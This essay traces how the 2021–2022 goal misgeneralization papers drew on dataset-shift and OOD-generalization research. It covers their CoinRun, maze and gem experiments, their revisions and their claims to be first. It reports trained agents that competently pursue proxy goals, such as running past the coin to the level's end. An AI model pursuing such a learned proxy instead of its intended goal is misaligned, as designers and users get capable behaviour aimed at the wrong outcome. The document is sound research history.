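# How the first goal misgeneralization papers cited dataset-shift research, and how they were received

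## Dataset shift, invariance and the idea of a wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained machine-learning system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. In the best-known case, an agent trained on the video game CoinRun ran past the coin it was supposed to collect, because in training the coin had always been at the far end of the level. Two papers brought the failure into the academic literature. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the coin experiment and several like it, after a first version circulated under another title in May 2021. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company DeepMind, added cases from other kinds of learning.

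Both papers claim some firsts. By the time they appeared, statisticians and machine-learning researchers had spent two decades studying models that fail when conditions change, and had developed terms for the ways this happens. It is hard to judge how much of the new failure those terms already covered without knowing both them and the terms the papers use.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it observes something (such as the pixels of a game screen), picks an action and receives a number called the reward. The rule that turns its observations into actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

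Langosco and colleagues write the reward as a function $R: S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}$, which takes the agent's state, its action and the resulting state, and returns a number. The designers choose $R$, which is supposed to express what they want. The agent learns in the training environments, and researchers then run it in test environments, usually with learning switched off. With learning off, $R$ still measures how well the agent is doing but no longer shapes its policy, so the agent can score badly throughout the test without changing its behavior.

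### Dataset shift

Most of the theory about changing conditions was developed for a simpler setting, supervised learning, where a model sees an input $x$ (an email) and has to produce the right output $y$ (spam or not). Textbook methods assume that training and test examples come from the same probability distribution. In the 2009 collection *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues set out to drop that assumption. Their opening example is a spam filter that took years to build, by which time the spam may have changed.

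The general definition is short. Dataset shift occurs when the joint distribution of inputs and outputs differs between training and test:

$$p_{\text{train}}(x, y) \neq p_{\text{test}}(x, y)$$

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, adopted this definition after finding at least six other names for the same idea, including "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points". They complained that the inconsistent names made it difficult to search the literature. A decade later, people began to ask whether the goal misgeneralization papers had searched it widely enough.

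The kinds of shift come from splitting the joint distribution into factors, which one can do in two ways:

$$p(x, y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes, but the right output for each input, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to classify cartoons of them. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the classifier saw no cartoons in training.

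In label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, the frequency of the outputs changes, so $p(y)$ differs while $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same. Their example is medical diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of sick people and 20% of healthy people cough. If 10% of the population is sick, someone who coughs is sick with probability 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18), or one in three, so the best guess is "healthy". If half the population is sick, that probability rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%, so the best guess becomes "sick", even though the cough rate within each group hasn't changed.

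In concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes while $p(x)$ does not. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives an example: two newspapers in different cities may receive the same stream of articles but classify different ones as local news. Both factors can also change at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set those cases aside as rarer and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve".

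Covariate shift need not do any harm. As Amos Storkey argues in the first chapter of the 2009 book, a model that has the true $p(y \mid x)$ can meet the inputs in any proportions and still answer correctly. Trouble starts when the model is too simple to express the true relation and has settled for a compromise that suits the training inputs. Takafumi Kanamori and Hidetoshi Shimodaira, in a later chapter, describe the standard repair, which is to weight each training example by

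$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

so that inputs common in use but rare in training count for more. The average weighted loss on training data then equals the expected loss on test data. The price is noisier estimates when data are limited. There is also a harder limit: the trick needs $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ to be above zero wherever $p_{\text{test}}(x)$ is. If no cartoon ever turned up in training, there is no cartoon to give extra weight to.

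The weights also require some knowledge of the test inputs. For covariate shift, *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) explicitly assumes that the distribution of inputs in the new setting is known, even though the right answers are not. This is the situation in domain adaptation, where engineers adjust a model to one known new domain, usually with unlabelled data from it. A hospital with a new scanner can do this because it has scans from the machine before any doctor has labelled them. Domain generalization is the harder task of training a model on several domains, such as scans from five hospitals, so that it works on scans from a sixth it has never seen. Both are kinds of out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization, which means performing well on data from a distribution other than the training one. The goal misgeneralization experiments are much closer to domain generalization, since the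 agent doesn't see the test environment beforehand.

### Learning the wrong cue

The term "dataset shift" describes a change in the data between training and deployment, but it doesn't explain why one model still works after the change and another fails. The usual illustration is an image classifier that has learned to associate cows with grass, and so may fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

Suppose a classifier learns to recognise cows from photographs that nearly all show cows in pastures. Looking for a cow-shaped animal and looking for grass would fit those photographs about equally well, but the two rules give different answers for a photograph of a cow on a beach. The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation, which means it holds in the training data but not in general. Relying on grass because it is the easier feature to learn is called shortcut learning.

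Underspecification is why nothing in training prevents this. In Shah and colleagues' formal account, $f_{\theta_1}$ and $f_{\theta_2}$ are the same network with different parameter settings. Both can score well on the training data yet differ on the test data, and the training score gives no grounds for preferring either. Which one training produces depends on the network's inductive biases (its built-in tendency towards some solutions over others) and on accidents such as the random starting values of the parameters. More photographs of the same pastures would not help, because the two rules would still give the same answers for them.

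Training on photographs from varied places might lead a learner to identify cows by their shape instead of by the grass around them. Invariant prediction relies only on relations that hold across all the training environments, as causal relations should. Suppose 95% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 60% in another's. The grass rule then works better in the first set than in the second, while the shape rule works equally well in both, so a learner that keeps only stable rules will drop the grass rule. Invariant risk minimization turns this idea into a training objective. The method works only if the environments differ in the right respect. If cows stand on grass equally often in every country, the grass rule looks as stable as the shape rule, and the learner has no reason to drop it.

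Langosco and colleagues suggest that invariant predictors might help an agent learn the true cause of its reward. A similar idea had already appeared in the 2009 book on dataset shift by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, in which the philosopher David Corfield argued that carrying expectations from one domain to another requires finding robust causal mechanisms.

### Two ways to fail

None of the terms so far distinguishes a model that performs badly in new conditions from one that skilfully pursues the wrong goal. Suppose someone who drives to the office every weekday sets out one Saturday for the dentist, who is off the same road, and meets a diversion. She might get lost, or she might handle the diversion well, park easily, and find that she is outside the office. In the second case she drove well but followed her usual route, which on every previous trip had taken her where she was supposed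 to be.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the machine version, with a hypothetical agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. Its reward is 1 for reaching a door, but on those mazes a reward of 1 for reaching something red would give identical scores. If the doors are then made blue and some red objects are added, the agent may head reliably for either the blue doors or the red objects. In the second case, in the paper's words, "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not".

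The maze was a thought experiment in Hubinger and colleagues' theory of mesa-optimizers, trained models that internally search over options and score them against an objective of their own. They distinguished this inner objective from the behavioral objective, which an observer would infer from the system's behavior. The later experiments needed only the notion of a behavioral objective.

Mikulik (2019) turned the remark into a framework in *2-D Robustness*, a short post published on 30 August 2019 on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. He had co-written the mesa-optimizer paper, and the idea came out of that work. He proposed that robustness, usually treated as a single quantity, has two axes, roughly capabilities and alignment. More robustness is then not always better, because with some systems one would rather they were totally confused in a new situation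 than competently pursued the wrong objective. He acknowledged that nobody yet had an obvious way to measure the two axes separately.

Readers of *2-D Robustness* challenged its distinction between capability failures and objective failures. One asked for an example of a capability failure that was not also an objective failure. Another offered an image classifier that misclassified a panda, and a third asked why that wasn't an objective failure if the objective was to classify pandas accurately. A more general objection was that one can invent a reward function under which any clumsy behaviour looks optimal, so observed behaviour alone can't separate skill from aim. The reply was that observers have other evidence. For instance, they can retrain a model slightly and see whether the missing skill appears, so the distinction may be usable in practice even if it isn't clean in principle.

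The panda problem applies directly to the older literature, which is mostly about classifiers. A network that misses a cow on a beach might be bad at finding cows or good at finding grass. Langosco and colleagues concede that these two explanations are hard to separate in supervised learning. They argue that reinforcement learning allows a formal separation, because capabilities there roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding the reward.

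Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, a forum post of 9 November 2020, named two kinds of robustness. An agent is capability robust if it performs well on its behavioral objective even off the training distribution. It is objective robust if the best possible policy for that behavioral objective is also acceptable by the standard of the objective it was trained under. These definitions apply to any agent, with or without an internal search process, which loosened the tie to mesa-optimizers. One commenter found them confusing without mathematics and asked what performing "well" could mean on unfamiliar data. A draft notice for the *Alignment Newsletter*, posted in the same thread, expressed doubt that there would be a clear divide between the two kinds of robustness.

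Langosco and colleagues say that Hubinger and colleagues and Mikulik were "perhaps the first" to draw the distinction explicitly. The "perhaps" is needed because Mikulik himself matches his two failure modes to what Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had called benign and malign failures in an earlier post. So the distinction is older than the 2019 paper, though it seems to have appeared mostly on forums and blogs until then.

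Distinguishing the two failures matters in practice because a remedy for one can make the other worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one of how the world responds to actions and one of what is rewarding. Improving the model of the world should make the agent more competent in new situations, but if the model of reward is systematically wrong, the same improvement makes the agent better at achieving the wrong goal.

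Goal misgeneralization is also distinct from a badly chosen reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses "goal misspecification" only for training objectives that fail to capture what the designers want, and notes that misgeneralization can happen even when the objective is perfect. The agent in the red-door maze had a correct reward function, but in training it had never seen a door that wasn't red or a red object that wasn't a door.

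### The papers, May 2021 to January 2023

- May 2021: the first preprint by Langosco and co-authors, which calls the phenomenon "objective robustness failure". A second version followed in June.
- 23 June 2021: two companion forum posts, one on the experiments and one on terminology.
- Summer 2021: the ICML 2021 conference site lists Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey's *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.
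- July 2022: the ICML 2022 paper, under its new title and with the term "goal misgeneralization", which Rohin Shah of DeepMind had proposed.
- October 2022: the DeepMind paper, together with a blog post of 7 October, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* by Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022).
- January 2023: the last revision of the Langosco preprint.

Three questions apply to each of them: what it cited, what it claimed was new, and who objected.

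## The 2021 preprint on objective robustness

The coin experiment came out of the AI Safety Camp, a program in which newcomers try out safety research in teams. According to *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*, Jack Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau formed one of the six teams at a four-month virtual camp, with Lauro Langosco as an outside collaborator. Lee Sharkey was on another team, which also used CoinRun but was trying to visualize what the neurons inside an agent respond to. The five posted *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* on 28 May 2021 and revised it on 8 June.

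Koch and colleagues had a background in AI alignment more than in statistics. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment non-profit, paid for part of their project, and they thank Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah for guidance throughout. They adopted the term "objective robustness" from Hubinger, and Shah was later the first author of the DeepMind paper.

### What counts as a failure

Koch and colleagues define an objective robustness failure using the reward function $R$ and a second function $R' \neq R$. The failure occurs when the environment changes after training and the agent scores badly on $R$ because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different objective", $R'$.

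The preprint's authors use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance to decide when an agent has an objective. On this view, a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does. An agent that moves at random therefore has no goal, but one that always heads for the right-hand wall does, whether or not anything inside it represents the wall as a goal. The authors admit that this definition is informal and that a rigorous one would be better.

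They then give three conditions that have to hold before the failure can occur:

- Training is varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over. Otherwise it tends to memorize sequences of actions, and these break down in a new environment.
- Some proxy $R'$ approximately tracks the true reward during training.
- The proxy and the true reward come apart in the test environment.

The authors regard the first two conditions as very weak, since almost any real problem calls for varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. Even all three together don't determine whether an agent will learn the proxy or the true reward. That depends on the agent's inductive biases. They take a list of risk factors from Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper on learned optimization. An agent is more likely to learn the proxy if the proxy is simpler than the true reward, if it gives frequent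 feedback where the true reward is rare, or if the true reward is hard to predict without it. In the last case a larger model may be safer, because it can better model the true reward. Their example is human evolution, which selected for descendants and produced people who want friendship, food and love.

### The experiments

All the test environments are modified games from Procgen, a benchmark of arcade-style games with procedurally generated levels. Koch and colleagues trained most agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, which is little computation by the standards of the field.

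In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right end. For the test, the authors generated new levels and put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, though it sometimes hit the coin by accident on the way. It had never seen these layouts, so getting through them shows that its skill at avoiding obstacles had carried over and that incompetence doesn't explain the missed coins.

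The authors also varied the share of training levels in which the coin's position was random. The June version lists shares of 0, 2, 3, 6 and 11%, while the May version lists 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10%. Every figure except zero rose by exactly one point, which looks more like a correction than a new set of runs. They tested each agent on levels where the coin's position was always random. They recorded a failure of capability if the agent died or got stuck, and a failure of objective if it missed the coin and reached the end of the level. Failures of objective became rarer as the share of randomized training levels rose, and a commenter on the Alignment Forum read the graph as showing that randomizing 2% of levels was enough to cut them to a third.

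The failure count measures the agent's goal only roughly. It leaves out an agent that is indifferent to the coin but runs into it by accident, and it includes one that tries for an awkwardly placed coin, misses and runs on. Neither problem is serious at 0%, where the behavior is easy to recognize, but at higher rates they make it harder to say exactly how much of the improvement is due to a change of goal.

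Three further tests produced other versions of the failure:

- In the first maze test, agents that had always found a piece of cheese in the upper right corner kept going to that corner after the authors moved the cheese.
- In the second, agents trained to reach a yellow gem had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, and they consistently chose the star.
- In the keys-and-chests test, agents that earned reward only for opening chests, and had trained where keys were scarce, went out of their way to collect every key when keys were plentiful, including keys they had no use for.

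The gem test fits the definition least well. The reward in training was for a yellow gem, and the test maze didn't contain one, so the star wasn't obviously the wrong choice. The authors say only that choosing it would be undesirable if the agent was meant to collect gems. The test is better evidence about inductive bias (this agent generalized by color and not by shape) than about failure. In the keys test, the agent still opened chests, and the harm was mostly wasted time. CoinRun remained the clearest case and the one later writers usually retell.

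### What the reference lists contain

The May version has 36 references. Sorted roughly by subject, they look like this:

| Subject | References | What the authors use them for |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples and attacks | 10 | Mainly to contrast a well-known kind of capability failure |
| AI alignment, including four forum posts | 9 | The concept, its name, the dangers, and the ideas for two test environments |
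| Algorithms, software, the benchmark and a textbook | 7 | Running and describing the experiments |
| OOD generalization | 4 | Defining the wider problem and suggesting a remedy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 2 | An analogy for why training leaves the goal ambiguous |
| Other | 4 | The intentional stance, examples of shift, and one risk factor for proxies |

The list has more than twice as many works on adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model fail) as on OOD generalization. It has as many forum posts, including *2-D Robustness* and *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, as works on OOD generalization.

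Koch and colleagues draw on all four of those OOD works in the text. They take their opening definition of the OOD problem from Martin Arjovsky's 2021 doctoral thesis. They cite the thesis again for the example of the cow on the beach, together with a 2018 paper by Beery, Van Horn and Perona on recognizing animals in unfamiliar places. The other two works are the paper on invariant risk minimization and one by Krueger and colleagues on risk extrapolation, a related method that tries to even out a model's errors across its training environments. Nearly all of the technical discussion of shift is based on these two papers.

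The preprint cites recent work even for the distinction between covariate shift and concept shift. Its source is a 2021 version of the risk extrapolation paper, not the statistical literature that had used those terms for years. The preprint also notes that the OOD problem goes by various names and lists three: OOD generalization, distributional shift and domain generalization. It doesn't list "dataset shift", an omission that is at least consistent with Moreno-Torres and colleagues' complaint about the field's inconsistent names.

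The version of 8 June 2021 adds two references to dataset-shift research. One is the 2009 volume *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. The other is Torralba and Efros's 2011 paper on bias in image datasets, which found that classifiers trained on one collection of photographs do markedly worse on another. Both are general references for the fact that models perform worse when the data change, and neither is about reinforcement learning. The preprint's account of what was new is the same as in the May version.

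The May reference list has a bigger gap on generalization in reinforcement learning than on dataset shift. Only one entry is directly about that subject, a report on a 2020 competition that used Procgen, which the authors cite as the source of their games. They mention in a footnote that Procgen's designers meant it to test generalization of capabilities, but they don't discuss what anyone had found with it. The list omits the 2018 OpenAI paper on measuring generalization in reinforcement learning that introduced CoinRun. It also omits any work on causal confusion, where a policy mistakes a correlate of the right action for its cause. A few other entries are about agents under changed conditions, such as a robot hand that trained in simulation and then had to work in the real world, but the authors cite these only as passing examples.

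### "Largely complementary"

Koch and colleagues describe existing research on OOD robustness as "largely complementary" to theirs. Their sketch of that research starts from a worst-case problem. A designer specifies a set $\mathcal{F}$ of environments that the model might meet, and looks for the parameters $\theta$ that give the best result in the worst of them. In symbols (the authors put it in words):

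$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{F}} \; \text{error}_e(\theta)$$

No model can do well on every conceivable distribution, so the choice of $\mathcal{F}$ reflects the designer's assumptions about the future. The designer also has data from only a few training environments and needs some assumption that connects them to the rest of $\mathcal{F}$. One option is to assume that $p(y \mid x)$ is the same everywhere, which permits only covariate shift. Another is to assume that the causal mechanism behind $y$ stays the same while anything may interfere with $x$. If smoking causes a disease, people may smoke more, or less, or for other reasons, but the effect of smoking on the lungs won't change.

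Based on the second assumption, the authors suggest addressing the problem by having agents learn invariant representations across sufficiently diverse environments. In CoinRun, that would mean moving the coin in some training levels, so that touching it was the only behavior that earned the reward in every level.

The authors offer their randomized-coin runs as support, but those runs show only that varying the coin's position helps under ordinary training. They report no agent trained with invariant risk minimization or risk extrapolation, so the preprint has no evidence on whether either method would do better than moving the coin in a few more training levels.

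"Complementary" also implies that the preprint and the OOD literature address different questions. The OOD literature explains that models generalize badly because they pick up spurious correlations. Koch and colleagues accept this and add that the result may be either incompetence or a wrong objective. They think the difference matters because an incompetent agent can do only limited damage. A self-driving car that fails to brake causes an accident, but an agent with the wrong objective can use everything it has learned to reach states that are arbitrarily bad by the true reward.

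On this account, the behavior and its consequences are new, and the cause was already known. But in their closing discussion, the authors argue that objective robustness is a natural category partly because its failures have "distinct causes". That is hard to square with the earlier passage, in which both kinds of failure arise from spurious correlations. They may mean the risk factors they list, such as a proxy that gives more frequent feedback than the true reward, but they never show that these factors produce wrong goals rather than ordinary incompetence.

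The argument also draws on older work on inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer tries to infer from an agent's behavior what reward it is maximizing. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that in a fixed environment, infinitely many reward functions may fit the same behavior. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh later separated two reasons for this. Some reward functions differ only in trivial ways, such as scale, and make the same actions optimal in every environment. Others make the same actions optimal in the observed environment but different actions optimal elsewhere, so an observer can tell them apart by watching the agent in more environments.

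Koch and colleagues treat the trained agent as an observer that has to infer the true reward from experience. It can't, because its history of play and reward fits "touch the coin" and "reach the wall" equally well. They agree that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to pick out the coin when coin and wall always went together, but argue that this ambiguity is exactly what makes the problem difficult. That is a fair reply to the objection, but it describes underspecification almost word for word, and no title in the May list concerns underspecification.

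### The claim to be first

The authors claim priority several times, with varying strength. In the May abstract they say, without qualification, that they provide the "first explicit empirical demonstrations of objective robustness failures". In the introduction they add "to our knowledge". In the related work section they write that, to their knowledge, they are the first to study objective robustness empirically.

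The last of these is easy to defend, since the term was about six months old. The claim to an explicit demonstration is fairly safe, because "explicit" leaves room for earlier experiments that produced the same behavior without isolating or naming it. A claim that nobody had ever shown a trained agent competently pursuing the wrong goal would be much stronger. Defending it would require a comparison with earlier reinforcement learning experiments, and the May reference list includes almost none. The authors acknowledge that practitioners "may generally be aware that this type of failure is possible" but say that discussion of it as a separate problem was lacking.

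They are more careful about what the experiments prove. They write that the results show the failure exists, but not that it will occur in problems anyone cares about, although they think there are good arguments that it will. They also expect that a better classification may one day replace the split between objectives and capabilities.

### The workshop version

A version of the preprint went to *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*, a one-day workshop held online on 23 July 2021 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The organizers wanted, among other things, methods that guide learning towards causal mechanisms so that models withstand distribution shift. In their call, they listed robustness to distribution shift and OOD generalization as a topic of interest (ICML, 2021). The authors were therefore showing their work to the neighboring field within two months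 of the first preprint.

This paper is number 55 of 108 on the workshop's list of *Accepted Papers*, with all five authors named. Others on the list deal with prediction under covariate shift, classification under label shift, domain adaptation, and how well invariant risk minimization works on deep networks. Only five of the 108 titles mention reinforcement learning. Langosco was also an author of a second accepted paper, on a method called neural variational gradient descent.

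The abstract changed between May and June. The May version ended with the argument that this type of failure is "critical to address". The June version, which also appears on the conference page under the names of Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey alone, omits that argument and instead emphasizes that the risks differ from those usually considered in the robustness literature. It also adds a reference to "a partial characterization of its causes", although the May text already contained the three conditions and the list of risk factors. Both versions claim the first explicit empirical demonstrations.

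The workshop gave the paper a poster rather than a short talk. The organizers say their list is not a proceedings, and neither the list nor the conference page includes reviews.

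## The ICML 2022 paper and its revisions

The paper that appeared at ICML in July 2022 kept the preprint's experiments but renamed the failure, defined it formally, and added new tests of what goal the CoinRun agent was pursuing. Its related-work section opened with out-of-distribution generalization instead of learned optimization, which had come first in the June 2021 preprint.

The conference published the paper in its proceedings, and the authors posted versions 3 to 7 of the preprint online between June 2022 and January 2023. The texts differ in small ways, some of which affect what the authors claim to have done first.

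### New authors and a new name

The ICML proceedings list five authors: Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch, Lee Sharkey, Jacob Pfau and David Krueger. James Le, who co-wrote the preprint, is not listed. Krueger joined after the first preprint. He proposed the new definition and one of the experiments, and he contributed heavily to the writing. He had already published on OOD generalization as first author of the risk extrapolation paper, which the preprint had drawn on.

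Laurent Orseau is an author of the online versions but not of the official ICML paper, because he joined after the conference's deadline for adding authors. The slides for the ICML talk by Langosco and colleagues do include his name. He ran the experiment that tests the new definition, which builds on a 2018 paper of his.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" gives two reasons for using the term "goal misgeneralization". The first is to avoid confusion with reward misspecification, in which the reward is badly chosen. For this reason it adopts the term from Shah and colleagues, whose paper it cites as forthcoming. The second reason is in a footnote, still there in version 7, which says that goal misgeneralization might be the same as misaligned mesa-optimization if mesa-optimization is defined broadly enough. The footnote prefers a separate term "to emphasize the connection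 to OOD generalization" and to avoid depending on a notion of optimization, and cites a 2021 talk by Shah for this.

That footnote fits a wider change of emphasis. In June 2021 the team had called the work of Hubinger and colleagues on learned optimization its main inspiration. The 2022 paper treats mesa-optimization, in which a trained model runs its own internal search, as a separate matter. A model can pursue the wrong goal in new conditions without running any such search, and a mesa-optimizer can have the right objective but pursue it by bad means, for instance when a prediction system makes self-fulfilling prophecies. The paper adds that its experiments neither demonstrate nor address mesa-optimization.

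The renaming was not quite complete. The appendix of version 4 still labels two kinds of behavior "OR Failure" and "CR Failure", where OR stands for objective robustness and CR for capability robustness. The abstract on the proceedings page calls goal misgeneralization a "robustness failure", while the preprint's abstract calls it a generalization failure.

### A test for having a goal

In 2021 the authors used Dennett's intentional stance to say when an agent has an objective, and admitted that this was informal. The 2022 reference list replaces Dennett with *Agents and devices*, the 2018 paper by Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg, which turns a similar idea into a calculation. It compares how probable a system's behavior is under two explanations, one with a goal and one without.

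As Langosco and colleagues apply it, the calculation has four steps:

1. Record a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of situations the policy met and actions it took.
2. Work out how probable $\tau$ is if the policy has a goal. This requires a set $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions that the policy might be pursuing, each with a prior weight $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$. For each $R$, imagine a policy that takes the best action for $R$ but acts at random with probability $\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ is unknown, average over all its values, and then over the reward functions:

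$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R) = \int_0^1 p_\varepsilon(\tau \mid R)\, d\varepsilon, \qquad p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \eta_{\text{agt}}(R)\, p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$$

3. Work out how probable $\tau$ is if the policy is a device, meaning a lookup table from current observations to actions. Allow for random actions in the same way and average over the possible tables. The result is $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$.
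4. Compare the two. If both explanations start out equally likely, the probability that the policy is an agent is

$$p(\text{agt} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

A policy then shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the test environment and the agent explanation fits its behavior there better than the device explanation. If the device explanation fits better, the low reward counts as a capability failure.

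This partly answers an objection that readers of *2-D Robustness* raised in 2019, that one can always invent a reward function under which clumsy behavior looks optimal. Here the candidate goals have to be fixed in advance, and a contrived goal is either missing from $\mathcal{R}$ or shares the prior weight with all the others. The drawback is that the result now depends on someone's choice of $\mathcal{R}$.

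"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" tests the definition on a maze in a 20-by-20 grid, where a policy can move up, down, left or right. Each candidate reward function gives 1 for being on one particular square and 0 everywhere else, and all have equal weight. The appendix adds one more candidate, a reward that follows the intended goal wherever it is. The devices have much less information, since they observe only whether the square directly ahead of them is empty, a wall, the start or the goal.

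The table gives the results for four kinds of behavior. The two middle columns are negative logarithms, so a smaller number means the explanation makes the behavior more probable.

| Behavior | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ | $p(\text{agt} \mid \tau)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions: goes to the goal in its fixed place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization: goes to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
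| Capability failure: wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust: goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the misgeneralizing policy, the gap is 15.9. If the logarithms are natural, its path is about eight million times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. For the wandering policy, the odds favor the device explanation by about 14 to 1.

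The misgeneralizing policy and the robust one correctly get the same score in the last column, because both pursue a goal. They differ only in reward. The new calculation therefore covers half of the definition, which is whether the policy has a goal. Determining whether it is the wrong goal still requires comparing the policy's behavior with what the designers wanted.

The authors scripted these four policies rather than training them. Three take the shortest path to some square, and the fourth moves randomly for 50 time steps unless it comes across the familiar route, which it then follows to the goal. They designed the misgeneralizing script to match what their trained agents had done in the cheese maze. So the experiment shows that the definition sorts clear cases correctly, which is a reasonable first check, but not that any trained agent in the paper meets it.

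"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" acknowledges that it is generally hard to define a useful prior over objectives and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. It also describes the division into agents and devices as somewhat restrictive, since a system made up of several agents doesn't fit it naturally. For CoinRun, the judgment that the agent has a goal is still based on watching it play.

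### What the agents were after

Two of the added results quantify behavior. The 2021 text reported that the agent trained on yellow gems "almost always" went for the yellow star over the red gem. The 2022 text gives the preference for color as 89% (n = 102). By a standard calculation, that result is compatible with a true rate of about 82% to 94%.

The other result came from a closer look at CoinRun. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization, is an actor-critic method. The critic learns to estimate future reward from the current position, and the actor, which is the policy, learns to choose actions that lead to high reward according to those estimates. If the agent ignores the coin, the cause could be the actor, the critic or both.

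Langosco and colleagues recorded the value the critic gave to 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The values were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped which parts of the screen most influenced the critic's estimate, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They warn that these maps alone can't rule out a small effect from the coin. Both tests nevertheless indicate that the critic had learned to assign high value to the end of the level rather than to the coin, which was the intended goal.

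They then made the end wall permeable. An actor that agreed with its critic should stop at the wall, where the critic's estimate is highest, or come back after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. They conclude that the critic and actor had learned different proxies, with the critic valuing being at the wall and the actor moving right. They call the latter a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They also point out that an agent might therefore pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value of every state.

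This revises the 2021 account, in which the agent's proxy was to "reach the far right end of the level". Ordinary training could not have distinguished that goal from moving right, because the level ended when the agent touched the coin at the end wall.

It also makes the CoinRun agent look a little less goal-directed. Moving right is close to a habit, and a lookup table with "right" in most of its entries would go through the wall too. But the agent also had to time its jumps and avoid enemies in levels it had never seen, which is hard to explain as habit. The agents-and-devices comparison is meant for this kind of dispute, but the paper reports it only for the gridworld.

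### What the reference list gained and lost

Version 4 has 60 references, against 36 in May 2021. The additions fill several of the gaps in the earlier list, especially on generalization.

The new text on OOD generalization cites Geirhos and colleagues (2020) on shortcut learning and D'Amour and colleagues (2020) on underspecification. It also cites Recht and colleagues (2019), who collected fresh test images for well-known benchmarks and found that existing classifiers did worse on them. The paper uses these works to explain why models are fragile. It then argues that the link between state and reward was underspecified in its own CoinRun and maze experiments, so goal misgeneralization was "unavoidable" if the algorithm's inductive biases didn't match what the designers intended.

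The preprint had described this ambiguity at length without calling it underspecification. The term makes it easier to see how the paper relates to earlier work, but it also leaves less in the paper that is new. If underspecification is why the agent ran past the coin, then D'Amour and colleagues had already described the cause for deep learning in general, and the contribution of Langosco and colleagues has to lie in the kind of failure that results.

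The additions on reinforcement learning are larger. In 2021 the only reference directly about generalization in that field had been a competition report. The new list replaces it with the paper by Cobbe and colleagues that introduced Procgen, and a new paragraph refers readers to a survey by Kirk and colleagues. It also cites work in three neighboring areas:

- sim-to-real transfer (Peng and colleagues, 2018), where a robot trains in simulation and then has to work in the physical world
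- robust reinforcement learning (Morimoto and Doya, 2005), which prepares a policy for disturbances and modelling errors
- offline reinforcement learning (Levine and colleagues, 2020), where an agent learns from recorded data and can't try out actions for itself

Cobbe and colleagues had drawn the benchmark's training and test levels from the same distribution, to see whether agents were memorizing levels. Langosco and colleagues note that their experiments differ from this usual purpose, because they changed the games so that the test levels came from a different distribution. They also explain that shift matters even before deployment, because an agent that learns as it plays changes its own data as each improvement to its policy takes it into different situations.

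The work of Singh and colleagues (2010) comes from a more distant field. They take an evolutionary view of intrinsic motivation and ask which internal rewards would lead a creature to reproductive success. Their question is close to the example of human evolution, which the preprint had presented without citing them.

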